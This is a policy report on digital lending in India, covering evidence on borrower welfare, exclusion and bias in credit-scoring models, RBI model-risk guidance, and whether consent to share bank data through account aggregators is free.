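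The trials show the same gap between repayment and welfare. In Kenya, customers on either side of the cutoff were equally likely to default on a first loan, but Bharadwaj and colleagues found less hardship on one side. In Mexico, Burlando and colleagues could not tell whether slower loans left people better off. Some of the delayed borrowers may have met an urgent need by borrowing elsewhere, which left them with cash to repay the delayed loan but more debt overall. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* reports that simple reminders substantially raised repayment of overdue digital loans in sub-Saharan Africa, but that the effects on well-being did not match those on behaviour.

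Default is also a poor measure of harm. In Malawi, as far as Brailovskaya and colleagues could learn, Airtel had not reported any defaulters to a credit bureau, so a borrower who never repaid kept the money and lost only the chance to borrow again. The Nigerian trial found higher well-being even though nearly a quarter of borrowers defaulted at least once.

Even the lender's profit does not always rise with repayment. Airtel's fees from customers who repaid covered the loans that were never repaid, and customers who paid late were the most profitable. A scoring model trained to predict profit could therefore select people who miss deadlines.

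A low default rate does rule out some harms. It means few borrowers have damaged their credit records, and lenders have not been making loans to people with no means of repaying. But the inclusion view holds only if borrowers like the grocer outnumber those like the tailor and the tea seller, and default rates don't show whether they do.

### Small digital loans in India

India's digital non-bank lenders approved about 34 million personal loans worth ₹647 billion between April and June 2026, according to IANS's *India's digital NBFC personal loan book grows 28 pc* (2026). The figures come from the Fintech Association for Consumer Empowerment (FACE), an industry body that the Reserve Bank recognises as a self-regulator. These loans averaged about US$200, and the average personal loan from a bank was roughly 24 times as large, according to Business Today's *Digital NBFCs vs banks* (2026).

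Arrears appear to be low and falling. In June 2026, 1.4% of the digital loan book was more than 90 days late. IANS's *Digital NBFCs sanction nearly 10 crore personal loans in 9 months* (2026) gives 1.9% for December 2025 and 3.3% for March 2023. Business Today's *Digital lending rises* (2025) described an earlier part of this decline as a sign of "healthier borrower behaviour and tighter underwriting standards".

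Tighter underwriting is the better supported of the two explanations. New-to-credit borrowers fell from 14.2% of fintech lenders' customers in June 2024 to 11.4% in June 2026, according to IANS's *Indian NBFC fintech loan book grows 21.2 pc in June* (2026). Lenders can cut arrears by choosing people who already have a record of repaying, even if no borrower's finances improve.

Growth in lending also makes the arrears rate look better. The digital loan book grew by 28% in the year to June 2026, and a loan made last month cannot be 90 days late. If a lender has ₹100 outstanding, of which ₹2 is overdue, and then lends another ₹28, its arrears rate falls from 2% to 1.6% even if no one catches up on a payment. Tracking all the loans made in a given month until they end would avoid this problem.

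Many borrowers return for another loan. Digital lenders approved 99 million loans between April and December 2025 but had 64.7 million accounts open at the end, so at least a third of the new loans had already closed or had never been drawn. The consultancy Redseer estimates that 69% of borrowers have taken more than one digital loan, according to IANS's *India's digital lending market grows 13-fold in 5 years* (2026). Redseer presents this as good for lenders, who earn more from each customer they keep. It also says that nearly two-thirds of the demand comes from people who would otherwise have borrowed informally. If so, many new loans replace debts to moneylenders or relatives, and whether borrowers gain depends on what the old debts cost them.

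The 69% includes people who cleared one loan before taking another, as well as people like the tea seller. Overlapping loans would be a better warning sign, but neither Redseer's estimate nor FACE's totals count them. Trouble may also show up in credit-card debt, since a borrower who runs up her card to keep up with an app loan improves the digital lenders' figures. FinBox, which sells technology to lenders, reports that credit-card debt between 91 and 360 days overdue rose by 44% in a year.

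The Reserve Bank has focused on whether lenders can absorb losses. In November 2023 it raised the risk weight on most unsecured consumer loans from 100% to 125%. A non-bank lender then had to hold ₹18.75 of its own capital against a ₹100 loan, up from ₹15, which made such lending less attractive. From April 2027, commercial banks will also have to set money aside for losses they expect, under directions described in the Reserve Bank's *Regulatory Initiatives in the Financial Sector* (2026). That change will affect non-bank digital lenders only indirectly, through the banks that fund them.

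The Reserve Bank's digital lending rules do more for borrowers by giving them a cooling-off period to return the money without a penalty. The Mexican evidence suggests that delaying the payout might work better. Borrowers there returned only 8% of loans within a week, whether or not the money had arrived late.

### How far the trials apply to loans that use bank records

The African studies cover people whom a lender's software had rejected or was unsure about. Better data should change these people's chances of getting a loan the most, so the studies are relevant to lending through aggregators. But they cover only part of that group. The Nigerian sample was 76% male and mostly educated to secondary level or beyond, and a third of it lived in Lagos. The Kenyan and Malawian customers already used mobile money. The Mexican study includes only people the lender had approved, so it can't measure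 the value of getting a loan.

Loan size is the biggest obstacle to applying the results in India. The average loan that uses aggregator data is about US$1,000, roughly 200 times the average M-Shwari loan, while Indian incomes are far less than 200 times Kenyan ones. A family can recover from a bad US$5 loan in a week or two. A US$1,000 loan could pay for equipment that raises a shopkeeper's income for years, or repaying it could take a large part of her earnings for a year. The trials therefore provide little evidence about the gains or harm from loans of that size.

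With many aggregator-based loans, the lender pays a shop directly for goods. The borrower never receives cash that she could spend on an emergency, so the Kenyan finding on hardship is a poor guide to these loans. Indian lenders also often keep monitoring the borrower's account after paying out the loan, which none of the four studies tested.

An Indian lender that already approves, at random, a few applicants it would otherwise refuse, to check its model, could repeat the Nigerian experiment fairly cheaply. A year later, researchers would ask those borrowers, and similar applicants the lender had refused, what they had earned, what they owed and what they had gone without.

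## Who is shut out or scored wrongly

An experiment of that kind could include only people who apply and whose records the lender's software can read. Many people are excluded because they leave few records or their records never reach the lender. Others get a worse score than they deserve because the software misreads how people like them earn and spend, and some get a loan that is smaller or more expensive than it should be. A lender's approval rate shows very little of this, since it covers only completed applications and counts every approval the same, whatever the loan's size or price.

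### People with no usable records

A labourer who earns and spends cash may have a bank account, but its records contain little that a model could use. A couple who share an account leave one set of records for two people. A woman whose household has one phone may have no number of her own to register with an aggregator, and someone without a smartphone can't use most loan apps. A trader who gives up digital payments stops adding to his payment history.

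Lenders and researchers also set minimum requirements, such as six months of account history. At the end of 2024, the aggregator network did not yet include joint accounts, so a woman who kept her savings in one with her husband had nothing to share through an aggregator, even if she used the account every day.

RBI (2025), the report of a committee that the Reserve Bank set up to study AI in finance, suggests that lenders could assess such people on utility payments, phone use or online shopping. Voice banking in regional languages could help those who can't read well. The committee thinks lenders who avoid AI risk widening the gap in rural areas, but it warns that biased algorithms could worsen the exclusion of people already outside formal finance. Scoring phone use, for example, may help a lender reach a cash-earning labourer who owns a phone while leaving someone who borrows a neighbour's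 phone further behind.

Lenders can't count the people who never apply, so measuring this kind of exclusion takes a household survey. Researchers would ask a random sample of adults whether they had wanted a loan in the past year, whether they had six months of transactions in an account of their own, and whether they had applied. The survey would also have to ask whose phone number the bank holds for the account, because a wrong number can keep lenders from seeing good records.

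### Records that never reach the lender

Sahamati estimates that about a third of data requests still returned nothing in 2025. A request can fail because the applicant gives up partway, the bank's systems don't respond, or the aggregator finds no account under the applicant's number. Some lenders that joined early stayed inactive because so many requests failed, but Sahamati reports that they are now coming back.

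The third problem arises when an applicant opened her main account with a phone number she has since dropped, or with her husband's. Sahamati reports that affordable-housing lenders have trouble identifying customers' main accounts, often because customers have several phone numbers.

Finding the wrong account can be worse for a borrower than finding none. Suppose the shopkeeper from the earlier example takes customers' payments in an account linked to her old phone number, and the aggregator finds only her household account. Using her main account, the invented model estimated a 7.6% chance of default. If the household account shows a surplus in only three months, the same formula gives 18.2%, and the lender refuses her. If the search had found nothing, the lender would probably have asked for a PDF of her statement, and she would have sent the right one.

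Some applicants also drop out because the lender works with an aggregator they have never joined, according to Business Standard's *Interoperability within AA network may reduce drop-offs at lender's end* (2026). Interoperability between aggregators should remove most of these cases, but it won't help an applicant whose bank has an old phone number on file.

A failed request doesn't always end an application, because many people can send a document instead. To measure the harm from failed requests, a lender would have to record where each application stopped, whether the applicant finished another way, and which bank she used. It should also break down the results by gender and region, since an overall failure rate of one in three could hide a much higher rate for some groups. The invented figures below show how losses at each stage can add up, assuming that everyone with usable records applies.

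| Stage | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Want a loan | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have usable records | 600 | 300 |
| Records reach the lender | 420 | 180 |
| Lender approves | 210 | 90 |

Records arrive for two-thirds of the people who have them, in line with Sahamati's estimate. The lender then approves half of the men and half of the women it can score, so its approval rates look fair. But 21% of the men who want a loan get one, compared with 9% of the women.

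### Payments that stand in for religion, caste, health or gender

A lender can learn something about an applicant's religion or caste without asking, because Indian names often indicate both and a bank statement contains many names. For *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability*, Ramesh, Wang and colleagues (2022) interviewed 29 financially stressed users of instant-loan apps, mostly in Karnataka and Tamil Nadu. They caution that Ramesh's caste and class, evident from name and dialect, may have influenced the answers. Software could draw similar conclusions from the names of an applicant's relatives and regular customers. Most instant-loan apps also disclose in their privacy policies that they collect addresses, PIN codes, the phone model and financial text messages.

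Payment records can reveal a person's religion even without names. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 applicants belong to a religious minority, and that 40% of them (60 people) give every month to a certain kind of charity, compared with 2% of the other 850 (17 people). Anyone who makes that payment has a 78% chance of belonging to the minority (60 out of 77). Suppose also that half of the minority spend heavily before a particular festival, compared with 10% of everyone else, and that within each group the two habits are unrelated. About 30 members of the minority and two other people will do both, so an applicant who does both has about a 95% chance of belonging to the minority.

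Most lenders have no reason to make this calculation, but a model can disadvantage a group without identifying it. Many Indian trades are still closely associated with particular castes. If most umbrella sellers in a town come from one caste, the simple model described earlier will refuse most of that caste's umbrella sellers, even if few of them would default. Deleting names and PIN codes would not prevent this, because the model never used them.

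Correcting that mistake would help both the trader and the lender. Accurate scores raise a harder problem. Someone who pays a dialysis clinic every week may really be more likely to default, and a lender that ignores those payments will probably lose money. Better data can't settle whether lenders should use such information, because the disagreement is about who should bear the cost of illness.

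Loan officers have prejudices too, and may turn an applicant down because of her face, name or address. RBI Governor Sanjay Malhotra has argued that AI can approve loans that humans would have turned down, according to TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*. Some borrowers whom Ramesh and colleagues interviewed felt that instant loans protected their privacy and dignity. The model should therefore be compared with the loan officer, and it could be the less biased of the two even if it is far from neutral.

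Women took 19.8% of aggregator-based loans, but Indian figures on gender do not show what causes the gap. If women made 20% of the applications, lenders approved them about as often as men. If women made 30%, their applications were about 58% as likely to succeed as men's. Telling these cases apart requires figures on applications as well as loans.

Equal approval rates wouldn't show that a model scores men and women fairly, so a lender needs to check the scores themselves. It could train a second model to predict applicants' gender from the features that the lending model uses. If the predictions are much better than chance, those features carry information about gender even though nobody entered it. The lender could also compare men and women who got the same score. If the model gives both a 10% chance of default, but 10% of the men and 6% of the women default, it is overstating the women's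 risk. This check works best if the lender also approves a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise reject. A simpler check is to change only the names on a statement and see whether the score changes.

Lenders can run these checks for gender because identity documents record it. To run them for caste or religion, a lender that doesn't hold this information would have to ask applicants or guess from their surnames. Either way, it would create a sensitive record that it could later misuse.

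Researchers and regulators differ over how to fix a model that fails. FinRegLab (2023) found that machine learning could make credit decisions fairer, because it gives lenders more tools for reducing disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral rule harms one group more than others. In June 2026 the Reserve Bank published a draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), under which lenders should assess fairness wherever a model might treat some customers unfairly. It suggests that they consider simplifying complex models or using fewer features. That could help if a feature such as a PIN code stands in for religion, but the umbrella traders lost out because the model was too simple.

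### Approval on worse terms

Suppose a tailor has an 8% chance of default. At the break-even prices used earlier, she should pay 19.6% interest. If the model overstates her risk at 12%, exactly the lender's cutoff, she still gets the loan but pays 25%. On ₹100,000 borrowed for a year, the mistake costs her about ₹5,400, but it doesn't show up in the lender's approval rate because she was approved. The lender might instead offer her only ₹60,000, which may be too little for the sewing machine she wanted to buy.

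Indian lenders appear to adjust loan size at least as readily as interest rates. At the large fintech that lends to kiosk owners, owners who took more in QR-code payments got larger loans at almost the same interest rate, so a study of interest rates alone would have missed most of the difference in loan terms.

The gap between the average loan to a woman and the average loan to a man varies by type of loan. CRIF High Mark's figures imply that women's business loans are about 39% the size of men's on average. Sahamati's figures put the ratio at about 96% in aggregator-based lending. Some of this similarity comes from loans for phones and appliances, which cost the same whoever buys them. Women's business loans may be smaller because their businesses are smaller, because they ask for less, or because lenders offer them less than they ask for.

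To separate these explanations, lenders would have to record both the amount each applicant requested and the amount they were offered. If an app displays an offer without asking how much the applicant wants, there is no requested amount to compare it with. Prices are easier to study because the key facts statement already gives the annual cost of every loan. Researchers could compare that cost for men and women with the same chance of default.

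That comparison has a weakness, because a higher price can itself cause defaults. Having to find an extra ₹5,400 makes the tailor more likely to miss a payment. If enough borrowers like her do, their default rate will rise towards the 12% that the model predicted, and the price will look fair. A lender could measure how much the price adds to defaults by varying it at random for a small number of borrowers, as the Nigerian app did with the size of first loans.

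American law partly covers this kind of loss. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an "adverse action" includes refusing credit in the amount or on the terms the applicant requested, unless the lender makes a counteroffer, according to the American Bar Association. If the tailor accepts ₹60,000 in place of ₹100,000, her loss doesn't count as an adverse action. The Reserve Bank of India's June draft covers pricing tools as well as credit scores. Under the draft, even a spreadsheet used to set interest rates would count as a model that lenders have to check.

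### What a refused applicant can demand

The Reserve Bank's recent work on lending models mostly concerns what lenders should do inside their own organisations. The first draft, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit* (RBI, August 2024), covered only the models lenders use to select, score and price borrowers. The AI committee reported on 13 August 2025. The Reserve Bank then widened its draft because lenders had begun using models in many other decisions (RBI, 2026). It issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*. The guidance applies to banks, credit bureaus and non-bank lenders of every size.

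The committee's eight members came from universities, government, a bank, Microsoft, a law firm and the Reserve Bank, and none came from a consumer group. One was Rahul Matthan, the lawyer who had expected competition between lenders to protect borrowers. The committee set out 26 recommendations and seven principles, including fairness, accountability and "Understandable by Design". Smita Jha, of the law firm Khaitan & Co, summarises the last of these as requiring systems to be understandable "to entities deploying them", which here means lenders and not applicants.

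The committee also wanted a more tolerant approach to compliance for low-risk AI, partly to encourage inclusion. A lender may see a model used to decide on ₹5,000 loans as low-risk even though the decisions matter a great deal to applicants. Under the final guidance, lenders grade the risk of their own models. They should consider the effects on consumers when they do so, and the board's risk committee should approve any model with a high grade.

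Accountability is clearer than it was. The committee had asked whether the lender, the firm that built the model or the data supplier should answer for a biased credit decision. The guidance makes the lender responsible, even if it bought the model, and the lender must check a bought model itself, whatever the seller has certified. *RBI Governor on AI Adoption* (Raj, 2026) reported that Malhotra had already told bankers in August 2026 that the bank would answer for the algorithm's decisions.

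The guidance does less for an applicant who wants to know why a lender refused her. In its June draft, the Reserve Bank asked lenders to make AI outputs explainable "to the extent required for the business process", with a higher standard for decisions that significantly affect customers. Lenders could still use a model they couldn't fully explain if they added extra checks. The draft did not require them to pass the explanation on to the applicant. The Reserve Bank's binding directions also prevailed wherever they conflicted with the draft, so an applicant who wants written reasons has to rely on other rules, such as the fair-practice rules for lenders or the data protection law. If one of those rules requires a lender to give reasons, the guidance makes it more likely that the lender will have a real explanation to give.

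In the United States, federal law already requires lenders to explain adverse credit decisions, as the National Consumer Law Center notes in its response to questions from Democrats on a congressional committee (NCLC 2026). These explanations are more useful when they are specific. The umbrella trader could do little if the lender told him only that his income was unstable, but if he learned that his account had shown a surplus in four months and he needed six, he could point out that he earns a year's income during the monsoon. He could also use the figure to game the model, which is one reason lenders prefer to be vague.

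In an online experiment, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority compared ways of explaining decisions made with an algorithm's help, partly by whether they helped people judge if a decision was wrong (*Credit where credit is due*, 2025). Indian lenders could test their refusal messages in the same way.

Who can correct a mistake depends on where it happened. If the bank's record is wrong, the bank has to fix it. If the lender's software labelled a gift from the trader's brother as a loan, the bank's record is accurate and only the lender can change the label. If the record and the label are both right but the model misjudges seasonal traders, there is no entry to correct. A July 2026 RBI draft would require lenders to set up a board-level data committee and keep a single authoritative version of each data item, according to ANI's *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026). This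 might help with the first two kinds of mistake, but an applicant would still need to find out that something was wrong.

The third kind of mistake calls for a person who can review the case and overrule the model. Under the final guidance, staff should be able to override a model or switch it off, and lenders should guard against employees accepting its recommendations without question. This matters most when conditions change suddenly. The committee warned that credit models may misjudge borrowers in a crisis because they rely on patterns that no longer hold. All 29 people whom Ramesh and colleagues interviewed had lost significant income during the pandemic, and a model trained on ordinary years would have had little basis for judging whether they would recover.

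However, the June draft left it to lenders to decide when a person should review a decision. It did say that customers dealing directly with an AI system should be told so and be able to ask for human help. That would let the umbrella trader talk to a person instead of a chatbot, but that person might not be able to change the refusal.

His best option under the draft was to complain to the lender, whose complaints process should cover any model that deals with customers. Under the draft, lenders also should not use any model that "harms consumer", but harm was not defined. Read literally, this would rule out almost every lending model, because each one refuses somebody who would have repaid.

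A lender could receive very few complaints about a model that regularly misjudges borrowers. Ramesh and colleagues found that people saw instant loans as a "boon" and felt indebted to the platforms, even after high fees or abuse. They tended to blame themselves when things went wrong. The sample was small and entirely urban, and it included only people who had used these apps.

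## Whether a borrower can refuse to share

An applicant has to approve a request to share her bank records before a lender can score them. Her consent is free if she understands what she is agreeing to, could borrow on acceptable terms without agreeing, and would not be judged a worse risk just for refusing. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. She may approve a request without noticing that it lets the lender fetch her records for a year. She may understand the request but find that no lender will consider her without a bank statement. Or she may have plenty of lenders to choose from, all of whom take a refusal to mean that she has something to hide.

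Clearer consent screens would reduce misunderstanding but would not give a borrower another lender. They could even make a refusal look worse, because a lender can infer more from it when the applicant clearly understood the request.

### What borrowers know

The best evidence on understanding comes from two CGAP surveys of Indian smartphone users. *Trust and Awareness Will Be Key for Open Finance Adoption in India* reports a survey of about 2,000 people between November 2023 and January 2024. CGAP (2025) describes a second survey, conducted with Sahamati, in which interviewers met 1,860 people between September and November 2024.

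| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of aggregators | 12% | 30% |
| Loan applicants who remembered an offer to use one | 29% | 38% |
| Loan applicants who remembered using one | 10% | 21% |
| Willing to share data for better loan offers | 18% | 30% |
| Would consider it | 15% | 41% |

The 30% figure excludes people who had already used an aggregator for a loan. In 2024, 35% of men and 25% of women had heard of aggregators, a gap of ten points, up from three a year earlier. Awareness was 35% among people with at least an upper secondary education and 18% among everyone else. Both surveys covered only people with smartphones, so awareness among all Indian adults is probably lower.

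A borrower who has heard of aggregators may still not understand a particular request. Researchers could test this by asking borrowers, a few minutes after they approve a request, which accounts the lender can see, for how long, and whether it can look again after paying out the loan.

Misunderstanding can lead people to refuse to share data as well as to agree. In the 2023 survey, 73% of those unwilling to use an aggregator said they were uncomfortable with a third party, and 44% disliked sharing financial data online. Many of these people were worried about the wrong company, because the aggregator cannot read the records and the lender can.

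The survey's figures on use depend on memory, so a borrower who tapped through an aggregator's screens without noticing them would be counted as never having used one. If everyone who remembered using an aggregator in 2024 also remembered the offer, nearly half of those offered one turned it down. That would suggest that refusing is easy, but some of these apparent refusals may be cases of unnoticed use. Checking people's answers against the aggregators' consent logs would show how many.

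CGAP's next study, *Personal Financial Management Tools Can Boost Financial Health in India*, surveyed 274 users of money-management apps in August and September 2025 but did not repeat these questions. The awareness figures are therefore two years old, and customers have linked nearly three times as many accounts since then.

### Willingness and necessity

The share of people open to using an aggregator rose from 33% to 71% in a year, but about two-thirds of that increase came from people who would only consider it. The question offered better loan terms in return, so the answers show that most people were open to trading their records for a good enough loan, but not whether they felt able to keep those records private.

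CGAP comes closer to measuring whether borrowers have to share their data. It reports that sharing was a condition of the loan for a fifth of those who shared bank data with a lender in 2024. Only about 370 people in the survey had applied for a loan, and not all of them shared bank data, so that fifth is at most 75 people. The figure also leaves out anyone who refused to share and went without a loan, for whom the condition mattered most.

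A borrower's options depend on what she is refusing. If she only objects to the aggregator, she can usually upload a PDF of her bank statements instead. If she objects to showing her bank records, she needs a credit bureau file good enough to borrow on without them, which a first-time borrower doesn't have. Interoperability will let her choose a different aggregator, but she will still be applying to the same lenders.

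### How silence comes to count against people

Even if no lender requires bank records, applicants may still have little choice but to share them. Suppose 400 applicants look identical to a lender until it sees their bank records. They fall into four equal groups, with default risks of 2%, 6%, 10% and 14%. The lender bases an applicant's rate on her own risk if she shares her records, and on the average risk of everyone who doesn't share if she declines. As in earlier examples, the lender pays 10% for its money and recovers nothing after a default.

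| Groups not yet sharing | Their average risk | Interest rate without sharing | Who gains by sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 6%, 10% and 14% | 8% | 19.6% | The 2% group (pays 12.2%) and the 6% group (pays 17.0%) |
| 10% and 14% | 12% | 25.0% | The 10% group (pays 22.2%) |
| 14% | 14% | 27.9% | Nobody |

At first the average risk is 8%, so the two safest groups share their records to get a lower rate. That raises the average among the rest to 12%, so the 10% group now does better by sharing too. Only the riskiest group is left, and the lender can tell an applicant's risk because she has not shared. Economists call this process unravelling.

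A woman with a 2% risk might not want a lender to see her payments to a clinic. If she withholds her records, the lender can't tell her apart from the riskiest group, so it charges her 27.9% instead of 12.2%. On ₹100,000 borrowed for a year, she pays about ₹15,700 more. If the lender refuses everyone with an estimated risk above 12%, she can't borrow from it.

A borrower who refuses to share on principle would pay less if more safe borrowers also refused. If 25 of the 100 safest applicants refused, the average risk among those who didn't share would be 11.6%, and the lender would charge them 24.4%. Each safe borrower who shares therefore raises the rate for those who don't. *Digital Currency, Data Monopoly and Extractive Adverse Selection in Payments and Lending* (Agur, Ari and Dell'Ariccia, 2022) describes the same effect in a model of payment companies that also lend.

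Unravelling works only if lenders can assume that people who don't share have chosen not to. In 2024 most Indian smartphone users had never heard of aggregators, so a lender could learn little from someone not having used one. As awareness spreads, a refusal will look more deliberate. Public information campaigns, which 79% of respondents found effective, may therefore help people understand their choice better while making a refusal more likely to count against them.

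### When control over data leaves borrowers worse off

In the example above, safe borrowers who share their records get a cheaper loan, but *Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2022) shows that even they can end up worse off.

Their model has one bank, one fintech, and borrowers who either always repay or always default. Each lender runs a test that never rejects a good borrower but catches only some of the bad ones. At first the bank has the better test because it holds the borrowers' account records. Borrowers can then choose to share those records with the fintech, whose better software gives it the better test once it has them. Some borrowers care so much about privacy that they never share.

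The bank and the fintech both worry about the winner's curse, the risk that a borrower accepts a lender's offer because the other lender tested her and turned her down. The lender with the weaker test faces more of this risk, so it sometimes makes no offer even to a borrower who passes its test. The wider the gap between the tests, the less competition the lender with the better test faces.

He and colleagues derive the average rate a good borrower pays:

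*average rate = L + (cap − L) × φ*

*L = (1 − w) / τ*

*φ = s / (τ × cap / (1 − w) − 1 + s)*

Here *w* and *s* are the shares of bad borrowers that the weaker and stronger tests catch, *τ* is the number of good borrowers for each bad one, and *cap* is the highest rate a lender can charge. *L* is the lowest rate either lender would offer, and φ is the chance that the weaker lender makes no offer to someone who passes its test.

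In one of their examples, the bank catches 40% of bad borrowers. The fintech catches 35%, or 80% once it has the bank's records. The cap is 36%. Suppose there are 800 good borrowers and 100 bad ones, and 2% of each group never share. Before sharing is possible, *τ* is 8, *L* is 8.1% and φ is 0.10, so good borrowers pay 11.0% on average.

Once sharing is possible, all the good borrowers who don't mind sharing do so, and so do about 93% of the bad ones. The rest of the bad borrowers don't share because the fintech's improved test would probably identify them. That leaves about 25 people who don't share, nine of whom will default.

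| | Before sharing was possible | Borrowers who share | Borrowers who don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate for a good borrower | 11.0% | 11.7% | 36.0% |
| Chance that a bad borrower gets a loan | 83% | 60% | 60% |

Every borrower is worse off than before, although nobody had to share. Good borrowers who share pay slightly more because the bank, which used to lead the fintech by five points, now trails it by 40 and competes less aggressively. They can't avoid the increase by refusing to share, because good borrowers who don't share pay 36%.

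The model sets lenders' cost of money at zero, so the direction of these changes matters more than their size. The loss for everyone also depends on one lender pulling far ahead. He and colleagues find that it disappears if there are several fintechs of similar ability, and that it could also disappear if banks catch up. Far more than two lenders compete in India, so a loss for everyone seems unlikely as long as the leading lenders' models are about equally good. The result for borrowers who insist on privacy is more robust. In every equilibrium He and colleagues describe, these borrowers end up no better off than before, and usually worse off.

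### What refusing costs applicants

In *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing*, Nam tested these ideas on about 2.3 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 to Auxmoney, Germany's largest online consumer lender. Applicants could choose whether to share four months of bank transactions, and the lender told them that sharing might help or hurt their application.

Nam compared applicants of similar age, income and credit score. Those who shared their records were more likely to get a loan, by up to 11.7 percentage points depending on their credit score, and paid interest rates up to 2.3 points lower. Nam also studied people who applied twice on the same day, first without sharing and then with sharing. Sharing raised their chance of approval by between 3.5 and 9.3 points. These people may have shared because they expected their records to help, so someone with less flattering records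 would probably gain less.

Nam tested whether lenders penalise applicants for not sharing by looking at approval rates for non-sharers as more people with similar profiles shared. When a group's sharing rate rose by 10 percentage points, the approval rate for its non-sharers fell by only 0.1 points. German applicants who refused therefore missed out on a benefit, but the lender hardly marked them down for refusing. This fits the theory, because only 8% of applicants shared over the whole period. If only the safest 8% shared in the unravelling example, the average risk among the rest would rise from 8% to just 8.5%. Unravelling may be further along among Indian lenders that routinely ask for bank records.

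The Indian study *When Privacy Protects but Excludes* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) measured what people would give up for privacy. It examined a large online lender that used to collect applicants' call records, partly to contact friends, relatives and colleagues if a borrower fell behind. On 1 January 2019 Google stopped Android apps from collecting these records. The study compared applicants on Android phones with iPhone users, whom the change did not affect.

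Applications from Android users rose by about 26%, but the lender became more cautious and their approval rate fell by 16 to 18 percentage points. Poorer, younger and first-time borrowers lost most, as did people from historically disadvantaged castes and tribes. Default rates hardly changed. Being refused could also have lasting effects, because a loan from this lender raised a person's chance of getting other formal credit over the next four years by 13.7 percentage points.

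More people applied even though fewer were approved, so the researchers inferred that applicants valued the privacy they had gained. They put its value at 14.3% of a month's income, and estimated that borrowers were slightly better off overall while the lender's profits fell by 15%. UCLA Anderson Review's *Privacy Comes at a Cost for Fintech Borrowers*, a summary of the same study, gives 20.8–36.3% of a month's income, so the estimate depends on how the researchers set up the model. It would also be too high if applicants did not realise that approvals had become harder to get. Some may have cared less about privacy than about debt collectors ringing their relatives, which is harder to do with bank records.

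Even so, the figures show how someone can mind sharing and still agree to it. The estimates imply that privacy is worth roughly ₹2,900 to ₹7,300 to a shopkeeper who earns ₹20,000 a month. In the unravelling example, a safe borrower who refuses to share pays an extra ₹15,700. Unless she values her bank records far more than these applicants valued their call records, she will share them, and the consent log will record only that she agreed.

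Unlike a consent screen, Google's rule stopped every Android user from sharing call records, so a lender could not penalise anyone for withholding them. Such a ban protects people who want privacy from the choices of people who don't, but it also prevents people whose data would have helped them from using it to show they are creditworthy. Rajan and Xiong (2024), in *Data Regulation in Credit Markets*, add that borrowers change their behaviour more when lenders use more data, which makes the data less reliable, so limits on collection can leave borrowers better off.

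Giving people control over their data can have a different effect from a ban. *Privacy Regulation and Fintech Lending*, a study of California's consumer privacy law, found that after the law took effect, online lenders' interest rates fell relative to other lenders', and their defaults fell by more than other lenders' did. Online lenders also turned down more applications. This suggests they had become better at telling safe borrowers from risky ones, perhaps because people share data more readily when the law protects them.

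### One consent for everything

In December 2025 Ashwini Kumar Tewari, a managing director of State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, questioned whether aggregator customers know what they are agreeing to. "Nobody understands the fine print. And they give a single consent for everything," Tewari told an industry event, according to Rediff Money's *SBI MD* (2025). Tewari said that firms used one approval for loans, wealth management and new accounts, and that regulators might impose a ban, as they had with online gambling, unless the industry built its own safeguards.

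These remarks carry some weight because State Bank of India is one of the network's most active members. Two days later, Sahamati welcomed the comments in its *Official Statement on the Account Aggregator Consent Mechanism* (2025) and promised to discuss additional guardrails with members. The statement did not dispute Tewari's description or say that each purpose needs its own consent.

Guidance that Sahamati (2026) presented to members in April includes a similar rule. If a customer shares data so that an app can help her manage her money, the firm must get separate consent before using the data to offer her any other product, such as a loan. Sahamati says the rule prevents "blanket consent structures", which suggests that Tewari's concern was realistic. The rule is part of a wider set of limits that includes the Fair Use templates.

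Separate consents deal with only half of Tewari's complaint. A customer who doesn't read one screen is unlikely to read three, and she may learn to approve requests faster as she gets more of them. Separate requests do let her agree to the loan and refuse the other requests, but only if the lender doesn't make the loan depend on all of them.

### The legal test

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires consent to be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous". This requirement takes effect in May 2027, under the timetable the government published with the Act's rules in November 2025.

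The aggregator system already meets parts of the legal standard for consent. The consent artefact sets out specific terms, and the customer has to actively approve them. An article in SCC Online, an Indian legal publication, argues that this makes compliance "structural rather than discretionary". That is fair for the requirements that consent be "specific" and "unambiguous", but the artefact does not record what would have happened if the customer had refused.

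If "unconditional" were read literally, a lender could not make any loan depend on a bank statement, and many lenders would stop lending to people without a credit history. The word seems to have a narrower meaning, since the Act limits consent to the data necessary for the stated purpose. In the Act's example, a telemedicine app asks for consent to use a customer's personal data for medical services and to access her phone contacts. Even if she agrees to both, her consent does not cover the contacts, because the service doesn't need them.

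By that standard, a lender could probably insist on bank records for a large unsecured loan to someone with no credit history. It would have more trouble justifying that demand to a customer with a good bureau file who wants to buy a phone in instalments, because Sahamati itself says lenders typically don't need bank statements for such loans. Making a loan conditional on consent to monitoring would be even harder to justify, because monitoring happens after the lender has decided to lend.

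Whether a borrower can refuse to share a record depends largely on how strictly regulators and courts interpret "necessary". Almost any record improves a prediction a little, so a lender could claim to need all of them. But in Rishabh's study of Indian small businesses, four summary figures provided more than half of the improvement that payment data made to predictions. A strict regulator could therefore ask why a lender needs every transaction.

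The Act doesn't define "free". An earlier bill from 2019, which the government later withdrew, used the test in the Indian Contract Act of 1872, under which coercion, undue influence, fraud, misrepresentation or mistake can make consent unfree. In one of the 1872 Act's examples, money is scarce, a banker will lend only at an unusually high rate, and the borrower accepts. The 1872 Act treats this as ordinary business, not undue influence. A court that followed this reasoning would probably find the shopkeeper's consent free, however badly she needed the loan and whatever the lender would have inferred from a refusal.

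The customer may also withdraw her consent, and the Act requires this to be as easy as giving it. But she bears the consequences of withdrawing, so the right is less useful to her if her loan agreement penalises her for using it.

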